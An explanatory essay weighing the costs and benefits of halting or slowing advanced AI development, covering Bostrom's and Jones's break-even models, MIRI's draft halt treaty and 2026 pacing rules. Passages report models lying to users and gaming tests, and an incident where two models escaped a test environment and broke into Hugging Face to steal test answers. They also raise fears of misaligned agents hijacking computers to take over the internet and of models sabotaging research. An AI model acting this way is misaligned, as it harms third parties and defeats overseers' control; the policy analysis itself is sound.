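| AI would prevent all of them, but each person saved lives only ten more years | 0.18 |
| All future generations count equally | About 0.0000001 |

The fourth row counts years of life instead of lives. Many of those who die in a given year are old, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. Giving 60 million people ten more years each would add 600 million years of life, compared with 328 billion lost in an extinction. If AI could also make old people young again, the figure would return to 0.73.

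Whether a year of safety research could reduce the risk by 0.73 percentage points depends on how large the initial risk is. If it is 1 percent, the research would have to remove nearly three quarters of it, which is implausible. If it is 50 percent, the research would have to remove only about one part in seventy. Two people who agree on the value of every life can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a halt because they estimate the initial risk differently.

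### Future people and present people

The last row of the table comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which concludes that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. If each of the 10^13 stars in our local supercluster of galaxies could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling it forgoes more than ten trillion possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses less than a billionth of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk by one percentage point therefore preserves an expected one percent of the total, which is more than a delay of ten million years would lose.

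On this view, almost any delay is worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. By the same reasoning, a halt would be wrong if it made extinction even slightly more likely, for example by starting a war over enforcement. Shulman and Thornley object in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the view would require even extreme sacrifices from people now alive to reduce the risk, which most voters would not accept, so democratic governments cannot base policy on it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

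Bostrom's 2003 paper also considers a "person-affecting" view, on which only people who exist now or will exist anyway matter. Someone who holds this view must weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the cures arrive. Bostrom (2026) works out this tradeoff in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will kill the patient if nobody treats it. The disease corresponds to the deaths that already happen, about 170,000 every day.

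His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they would have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for good, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer expected life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

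Few people propose never launching it, so Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait. He lets the risk start at p and fall by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances, while people continue to die at a constant rate. The best moment to launch comes when another year would cost more in ordinary deaths than it gains in safety. His formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
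|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

A long wait before launch makes sense only when the initial risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, launching at once is better because waiting reduces the risk so little, and if it is very fast, only a short wait is needed.

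These waits are probably too short, because the model's death rate is too high. To get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant death rate, Bostrom sets the rate at 2.5 percent a year. The actual rate is about 0.75 percent, because most people alive today are young enough to have decades left. With the actual rate in the formula, the eight-month wait in the middle row becomes about eleven years, or somewhat less after accounting for the population's ageing. Bostrom's model is sound for comparing lifespans, but it overstates the deaths during a short delay by more than a factor of three.

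A later version of the model separates the time before a superintelligent system exists from the time between its completion and its release. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after completion, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help with their work. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would hurry through the first two of the four stages and stop in stage 3, while the system is still inside its developer. His case for continuing therefore depends on someone being able to stop at a late stage, when the developer has the most to gain from going ahead.

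He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories. A temporary pause might also become permanent, which by his calculations would be the worst outcome.

The best date for superintelligence differs from person to person. Old, sick and very poor people have less to lose if it goes wrong and less time to wait for better odds, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait through decades of safety research. Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst-off should therefore move faster. But the young would bear most of the loss if it went wrong, and many of them would not choose to take the risk.

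Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. He objects partly as someone alive today, who at 58 worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom claims less than the phrase "full speed ahead" suggests. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that it does not by itself support any particular policy, and its online preface says that Bostrom had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside to keep the text from growing. His 2003 argument that reducing existential risk matters more than speed suggests that the second analysis would favour more caution.

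### What extra wealth is worth

Economists have approached the same choice through the value that people place on money and safety. In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a constant risk of extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

annual risk × value of a year of life < growth rate

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. For an average American the multiple is about 6. If the risk is 1 percent a year, the cost is 6 percent and the gain is 10 percent, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2 percent, the cost is 12 percent and society should stop immediately.

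As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to money, so at some point they should stop running the AI. When that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls. In Jones's model, if the risk of extinction is 1 percent a year and that value falls slowly (logarithmic utility), people run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it falls faster, as many economists assume, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk.

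Jones then considers a one-time risk. Under the faster decline, people should accept at most a 4.9 percent chance of extinction in return for 10 percent growth. Infinite wealth would raise the limit only to 7.1 percent, because extra wealth eventually does little to improve life. But if AI also halved the death rate, the limit would rise to 29 percent. Longer lives directly offset the chance of an early death, which money cannot do, so most of the economic case for taking a large risk comes from cures for disease.

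Jones's model offers no option to wait for a safer launch. *"The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk"* (Houlden, 2024) adds pauses and growth from sources other than AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks. A 2025 correction to the code showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases. Jones also points out that many people think a 10 percent chance of everyone dying is worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, though his model treats the two as equal.

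Jones's later work gives more support to the case for delay. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American's annual income. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that in most scenarios it is worth spending at least 1 percent of national income every year on reducing the risk, even if future generations count for nothing. Jones has research and precautions in mind, but the same reasoning would justify giving up a good deal of growth for a delay that made AI safer.

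### Whether the benefits need superintelligence

In all these calculations, a halt means losing all of AI's benefits. But a halt could leave existing models running, and companies could still build specialised tools, so the only benefits lost would be those that further scaling of general AI would have added.

Results from 2026 show how much specialised and general AI systems can already do. Google DeepMind's specialised hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Microsoft's MAI-DxO combines the two approaches by taking general language models through a doctor's routine of asking questions and ordering tests. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft reported that it solved 83 percent of very hard simulated cases,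 against 36 percent for generalist physicians with reference materials. In mathematics the gains came from general systems. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Its model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt.

Better forecasts don't require general AI. Better diagnosis seems to require it, but a halt that left current models in use would preserve that benefit. Of these examples, mathematics best supports continuing, because the results came from a new and more capable general model. However, a proof may take decades to help a patient, if it ever does.

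The physicist Anthony Aguirre would keep specialised tools but prevent anyone from building general systems that outperform human experts. He proposes indefinite hard limits on the compute used to train a single neural network and on the speed at which it runs. Aguirre thinks people could still have nearly all the benefits they really want from safer, more transparent designs. If some benefits turned out to need superhuman general AI, humanity could develop it later, carefully and by common decision. He set his limit just above the leading systems of September 2024, when GPT-4 represented about 10^25 FLOP of training. The models of late 2026 are well past it. Adopting that limit now would mean withdrawing products that people use every day, which would be much harder for a government than forbidding new ones.

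Those who want to continue reply that specialised tools help with only one step at a time. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize, but a biologist still has to decide which protein matters, design the experiment and find out why it failed. Amodei expects the large gains to come from a "virtual biologist" that does all of this, and he says the most common misunderstanding of his argument is that he means AI as a tool for analysing data. Jones's argument about weak links supports him. If the slowest task limits all of medicine, a superb tool for one task adds little, and only a system that can take on most of the tasks will deliver a century of progress in a decade.

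But weak links also affect when the benefits and harms arrive. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that the large gains won't come until AI has automated most of the tasks in a chain, while someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link. A model that is superhuman at programming and mediocre at everything else could help attack the financial system years before it could run a drug company. The dangers of general AI may therefore arrive well before its largest benefits, which is a reason to be careful at the point where Amodei and Bostrom see the most to gain.

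Specialised medicine would also reduce the number of deaths during a delay. Bostrom accepts that if people expected ageing to slow by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch, since the risk of dying in that time would be lower than over ten years at today's rates. If specialised tools and existing models could prevent half of all deaths by themselves, a year's delay would break even if it cut the risk from superintelligence by 0.37 percentage points, instead of 0.73.

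## The case that governments could halt it by treaty

On the break-even figures, a delay is worthwhile when the risk is high and the extra time would reduce it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think disaster is almost certain. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would cause human extinction, whoever built it. In November 2025, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty to prevent this.

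Training produces a model's weights, but nobody can read a goal from those weights or write one into them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft, points to failures on much easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and some models exploit loopholes in their tests or lie to users. With a superintelligence, people might not live to correct their first serious mistake. The draft doesn't fully defend this claim, and it says that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt.

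If any superintelligence endangers everyone, a halt has to cover every country. By one estimate, if the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others continue, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The same danger gives each government a selfish reason to join. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. But according to the draft itself, neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign a treaty.

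Yudkowsky and Soares also think a halt is physically possible, because advanced AI depends on a few things that are hard to make or hide. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a companion text to their book, describes the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Each machine is the size of a school bus and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Another country would probably need more than a decade to copy the whole chain. Large numbers of finished chips are also hard to hide, because 100,000 of them use as much electricity as a small city. A hidden site could generate its own power from diesel, but 200,000 chips would need about 20 tank trucks of fuel every day.

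### What the draft agreement requires

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all other states. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections. In an emergency, it could immediately tighten the limits for up to thirty days. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the coalition, which would give those countries a reason to join.

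The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer has to submit its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

These limits are low. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would be 100 times the upper limit, and 50 to 100 models were already above it in mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The authors chose this rule because many of the models have public weights. Governments can't recall those weights, but they can still prevent large modifications. The authors call their numbers best guesses, and set them low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

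To make secret training difficult, the draft allows clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed each performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so 16 would reach the lower limit in

10^22 / (16 × 10^15) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

and the upper limit in two years. A hobbyist with a few chips would be unlikely to break either limit by accident, and a cheat would have to run the largest unmonitored cluster continuously for two years.

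Governments would also have to find the chips that already exist. They would start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to see and the quickest to misuse.

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have registered it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
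| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the very largest clusters, each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a banned run. Governments would therefore need to use satellite images, sales records and intelligence to locate the large data centres before the agreement takes effect. The draft gives inconsistent deadlines for small clusters. Its legal text gives countries 120 days to locate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and move it to a monitored site, while the schedule in its appendix allows two years. The longer deadline is more realistic, because the authors expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

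Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Smaller clusters might have to move into larger data centres, where the owners would use them remotely. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors tracked each chip to a monitored site, though the council could cap annual production.

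The draft also restricts research into better methods for training general AI, methods for training across many small sites, improvements in chip manufacturing, and more efficient chip designs. Work on specific uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal. The authors estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them, track where they work, and offer asylum to those who report violations.

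### Enforcement and the end of the halt

A member under suspicion would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. If these failed, any member with credible evidence could use what the draft calls Protective Actions, including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Countries outside the agreement would face the same threat. A member could leave only after giving a year's notice and surrendering or disabling its large clusters.

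The cited precedents are the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, both attacks on a much weaker country. The draft has a serious gap in enforcement between its two leading members. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. The other would then have to rely on its own spies and, if they found something, decide whether to attack a nuclear power.

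The proposed halt has no end date. The proposal is to lift it once alignment research (the study of how to make AI do what people intend) has a record of solving its problems over many years, experts agree on methods that would work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. A single, globally monitored project could then proceed. The agreement is meant to be able to last for decades, because five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Some of the people behind AI 2027 would instead let development continue slowly over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

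In a LessWrong discussion of the draft, one reader responded to the objection that it has no exit plan by saying that it creates a council with the power to change the rules. This only partly answers the objection, because the council would have the authority to end the halt but no test for deciding when, and one veto could prolong it indefinitely.

### Why the authors include research and want to stop early

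The draft calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" but includes the restriction because better methods would undo the limits on training. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train now would take 3.3 × 10^23 next year and less than 10^22 in a little over four years, when anyone could train it without permission.

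A single discovery can greatly reduce the compute needed. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, reduced it by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. The next such discovery could come with little warning, and a method unrelated to today's might need very few chips. Without limits on research, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers, which the paper describes as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

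They want the halt to begin before stage 3, and they would accept stopping too soon because they doubt that anyone can predict which training run will produce the first dangerous model. By stage 3, a limit on training would come too late, and inspectors would have to distinguish harmful uses of a model from ordinary ones, which is much harder than detecting a large training run.

A model that can do much of the work of AI research causes the same difficulty in stage 2. According to the draft, existing models didn't obviously contribute enough to that work to matter as of August 2025. That is no longer a safe assumption, given what Anthropic and METR reported in late 2026. A treaty signed now would have to control the use of existing models much more strictly or withdraw the most capable ones, so the draft's promise to leave current AI in use has become harder to keep.

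### Which measures are ready

Three of the draft's four authors had already listed 35 measures that a halt might use. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues graded each measure by whether the technology it needed existed.

| Readiness | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High: no technological hurdle | 15 | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, closing chip factories, setting compute limits, protecting whistleblowers, espionage |
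| Medium: needs significant effort | 12 | Moving chips into declared data centres, inspecting chip factories, defining and banning dangerous research, building chips that can only run finished models |
| Low: no working prototype | 8 | Chips that report their location or enforce limits on their use, AI auditors, models that nobody can retrain |

The draft relies mostly on measures graded high or medium. It puts inspectors inside data centres because chips that could securely report their own use did not exist, and the draft estimated that they would take another two to five years to develop. Such chips would make the halt less intrusive, but the first inspections could begin without them.

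A high grade covers only the technology. Tracking chip shipments gets a high grade, yet the draft estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 is more than 6,000 times the size of the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored. The methods for tracking chips are available, but governments have not applied them thoroughly enough to know where all the chips are.

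### Other ways to halt

Other plans would control fewer things, or control them at a different time.

| Plan | What authorities must control | Stage at which it works best |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Training, large clusters, new chips, chip use and research | Stage 1 |
| Chip-production moratorium | Factories that make advanced AI chips | Early stage 1 |
| *A Narrow Path* | Licences for AI development, and any use of AI to improve AI | Stage 1 |
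| Aguirre's proposal | Total training compute and the speed at which AI systems run | Stage 1 or 2 |
| Late emergency stop | Nearly all AI chips, research and existing models, and perhaps home computers | Stage 3 or 4 |

The moratorium on chip production is the simplest option. Production depends on a few dozen advanced factories, which are expensive, large and fragile. Rival states could check from outside that these had stopped making AI chips, without access to each other's data centres. Barnett and colleagues think one country could impose the moratorium alone as a last resort. In 2025 they expected the world's AI compute to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Most of the chips they were worried about therefore did not exist yet, but each month of delay adds chips that a moratorium would leave running.

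They also think the moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without limits on research. This seems too optimistic. If methods kept improving threefold each year, they would make up for the missing tenfold growth in about two years and the missing hundredfold growth in about four. The delay would be longer if a shortage of chips for experiments slowed the discovery of new methods, but how much it would slow discovery is one of the main uncertainties about an intelligence explosion.

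*A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2024) begins with laws that countries could pass immediately and adds international institutions later. Governments would license developers according to the compute they use, require them to justify the safety of their systems, and forbid the use of AI to improve AI. This ban is meant to prevent stage 2 altogether. The blogger starship006 (2024) found the ban extreme and thought it would make policymakers less willing to take the plan seriously. It would be even more disruptive now, because companies already use AI throughout their research.

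*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) combines compute caps with legal liability for the most dangerous systems. A worked example in its *Appendixes* caps training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and the speed of a running AI system at 10^20 FLOP per second. The United States would first ask companies to stop larger training runs, and might withdraw the request if other countries refused to do the same. A new international agency would later oversee the caps and could lower them as methods improved. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence.

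Aguirre also closes some loopholes in how developers count compute. If a developer uses a large model to train a small one, the small model's total includes the compute used to train both. The cap on running speed covers every computation that could have affected an output, so copies of a model working together on research would presumably count as one system. But that cap, 10^20 FLOP per second, is roughly the output of 100,000 H100s. If each copy of a very large model needs a couple of dozen chips, that is enough for about 4,000 copies, which could speed up AI research considerably. The proposal addresses stage 2 more directly than MIRI's draft does, but its speed cap would need to be much lower to prevent that stage. It would also eventually rely on chips that enforce the caps themselves, a measure that Barnett and colleagues graded low.

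The late emergency stop assumes that leaders will act only after AI has done serious harm. They would first deal with the emergency and then shut off or closely monitor AI chips around the world. The public would probably support drastic action by then, but the authorities would have more to control and less time to prepare than with any earlier halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) therefore argues for building an "off switch" in advance, meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop AI development on demand. People who oppose a halt today could still support this, because it leaves the decision to halt for later.

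### The call for a prohibition

Many more people have endorsed a prohibition than any of these plans. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates. The statement's website later showed 71,390 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories.

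The statement is very short, which helps explain how people with such different politics could sign it. It sets no compute limit and doesn't mention inspections or military force, so signing it does not mean endorsing MIRI's treaty. It also gives the public a say, whereas under MIRI's draft the council could lift the halt without any evidence of public support.

### What a halt would cost

The draft concedes that its plan would forgo some benefits of AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. Inspections could also expose company and state secrets. The lead may be small if Chinese companies really are only about six months behind, but American companies would still lose an advantage they have spent heavily to gain, and their government would have to let Chinese inspectors into their data centres.

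The lost benefits are a more serious problem for the argument that a 10 percent risk is enough. If superintelligence would prevent all deaths, a halt that eliminated a 10 percent risk would lose as many lives as it saved if it lasted just under 14 years (10 divided by 0.73), and a longer halt would lose more than it saved. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the halt could last about 137 years before reaching that point. Giving full weight to future generations would justify a much longer wait. A 10 percent risk therefore supports a pause more clearly than the decades-long halt that MIRI has in mind. A halt of that length is easier to defend on Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the risk is close to 100 percent.

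The surveillance would fall most heavily on researchers. American and Chinese officials could interview them, auditors could work inside their organisations, and teaching or publishing prohibited methods would be illegal. The draft leaves penalties to each country but says they may need to be severe. It also suggests that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. In the United States, such rules could conflict with freedom of speech. In 1979, the government tried to stop a publication from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the nuclear secrecy law was constitutional.

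Critics could reasonably fear that a government would use these powers against its opponents. Large AI systems would run only in places that officials monitor, and officials would know who was working on what. The paper accepts that the agreement could be misused but argues that the present course is far more dangerous. If a company managed to build a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the world's most powerful technology. A halt would give governments time to prevent that. The paper also notes that the United States already monitors communications, inspects nuclear sites and restricts nuclear research. It proposes narrow legal powers, transparency and international oversight as safeguards.

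They doubt that anyone could control superintelligence, yet their reply is strongest for readers who think it is both near and controllable. Someone who expects AI to spread over decades would see much less danger in the present course. An earlier assessment by two of them, Barnett and Scher, also weakens the comparison. They rated the risk of permanent authoritarian rule as medium both under a halt and if governments continued to regulate AI lightly. They gave a high rating only to an American government project to build superintelligence first. But they expect governments to take more control as AI becomes more important, so the present course could turn into such a project.

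The proposed safeguards are also weaker than they sound, because the draft gives the Executive Council the final say on amendments. Other countries could suggest changes, but the council could ignore them. Unless the council admitted more members, two governments would oversee most of the world's AI computing for as long as either of them wanted the halt to continue.

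## The case for slowing development without halting it

Many people who fear superintelligence would not go as far as MIRI's draft treaty. They would let companies keep training and selling models but make each advance take longer, so that safety work can keep up. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls this "flattening the curve" of AI progress. Leicht thinks a pause would be a blunder, because developers would later have to resume from a worse position. With pacing, a government could speed up development when it felt secure and slow it down when its institutions were falling behind.

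### What the extra time would be for

In 2023 an open letter proposed a pause in the largest training runs. Amodei thinks the proposal made little sense at the time, because nobody had a good use for the pause. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or cheating, so trying to align them was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Models in 2026 can act coherently, deceive and cheat, so researchers can catch them misbehaving, look for the cause and test a remedy. Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spend that time on alignment.

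Current models also do some of the safety research. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a commenter who used to think slowing down was pointless but, after seeing how much AI agents sped up the best alignment researchers, now thinks six more months might decide the outcome. Mowshowitz also quotes a Google DeepMind safety researcher who thinks such work is limited because researchers can test whether a model behaves well but can't yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Extra time will help much less if experiments on today's models reveal little about stronger ones.

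Carlsmith argues more generally that safe development depends on three abilities: making each new level of capability safe, judging how risky the next step is, and holding back when necessary, which he calls "capability restraint". Without enough time, developers will fail to make the next generation safe, even if AI does the alignment research, because the AI needs time too. Some opponents of restraint accept that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing down, and Carlsmith says they are, in effect, planning to die in those scenarios.

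His own proposal is to "build the brakes" by creating the option of restraint now and using it if the evidence of danger gets stronger. He worries that international restraint could concentrate power in a few hands or give authoritarian governments an advantage, and that a badly run slowdown could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. He is fairly pessimistic about both domestic rules and treaties, though less so about domestic rules.

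Slowing development also loses fewer benefits than halting it. A company that does less research can use more of its chips to serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which the share of a company's compute that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Hospitals and scientists would still get better models, only less often. A year's delay would therefore need a smaller reduction in extinction risk to break even than the 0.73 percentage points needed when a whole year of cures is lost.

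Revenue from customers may make a slowdown easier to sustain, because investors have less reason to fight a rule that keeps their data centres in use. A government can also set domestic limits without waiting for a treaty, and adjust them as it learns.

### The July letter and Amodei's essays

Support within AI companies for pacing development became public in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had caused a security breach. Two models, one an unreleased prototype, escaped from a closed test environment onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. OpenAI's chief executive,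 Sam Altman, said the breach also forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated research might soon advance faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the employees, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of slowing down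 later.

The letter had 1,224 signatures within about a day. By one count on its first evening, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The signatories were a small minority but unusually senior, and included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

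Amodei went further in September and called for a slowdown to begin. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face breach, which had shown him what a group of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He proposed that every leading company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that their governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states.

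His November essay turns this into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and give evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A speed limit would prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement.

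Amodei rejects a stop for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the rivalry with authoritarian states bears on whether a stop is feasible, since the other two are reasons not to want one.

Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. The company has also paused some launches, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using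 it in capabilities research.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much any of this slows the company down. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a pretraining run and moved its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would be tempted to expose such a public claim if it were false. That offers some reassurance, but much less than an audit would.

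### How to set a pace, and how to cheat

A company's progress depends on its compute, so one way to slow that progress is to make the company use some of its compute for something else. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in the week after the letter, contains several draft rules of this kind. One might require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to run models for outside customers, which would leave less for training and experiments. Raising the requirement to 100 percent would amount to a pause.

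A company could get around this rule by having a customer pay to run its model, use it to produce training data, and sell the data back. It could also train on its customers' conversations, or stockpile training data before the rule took effect. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. Auditors with extensive internal access would check what the chips were doing, and whistleblowers would have legal protection.

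Larsen and Dean propose capping the share of compute that goes to research on capabilities. A company would log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours and data used, and classify the job by whether it improved capabilities. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would then verify them. In their example, a company starts with 66 percent of its compute going to capabilities, including the customer traffic it trains on, and cuts this to 20 percent.

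The weak point of the cap is classification. Much research improves both capabilities and safety, and a company under pressure could put a doubtful project in the wrong category or do the work on unlogged rented chips. Staff might do this without intending to deceive. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that additional checks could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of total compute, a company under a 15 percent cap might be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than the law allowed.

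A required minimum of safety research raises the same classification problem. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results of that research and nearly all of its code, so a company that used the safety allowance to improve its models would pay for the improvement and then give it to its competitors. The minimum might start at 5 percent of compute and rise to 25 percent. Auditors could approve redactions, such as code that would reveal a model's design, but companies would be tempted to ask for too many. If auditors allowed too few, companies would keep their best models and methods out of the published experiments, making the research less relevant to the systems that matter.

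A 70 percent minimum for customers and a 25 percent minimum for safety would leave 5 percent of compute for capabilities, a thirteenfold cut from the 66 percent in Larsen and Dean's example. The AI Futures Project assumes that useful discoveries from the safety research would be worth another 5 percent, which would make the effective cut closer to sevenfold.

A waiting period targets recursive self-improvement more directly. Under this rule, a developer could sell a new model as soon as it passed its tests but would have to wait before using it to build the next one. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. The AI Futures Project suggested about nine months. A wait would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. The rule would slow development significantly only if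 new models greatly speed up research, so people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming would lose little by accepting it.

The easiest way to cheat would be to exploit the definition of which models must wait. Amodei's version covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make a series of updates that are each too small to trigger the wait. Staff could also describe capabilities research as testing or safety work, which most versions of the rule would exempt. To catch this, an auditor would have to read what the models were actually doing. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as equal to waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period matters more as AI takes over the research.

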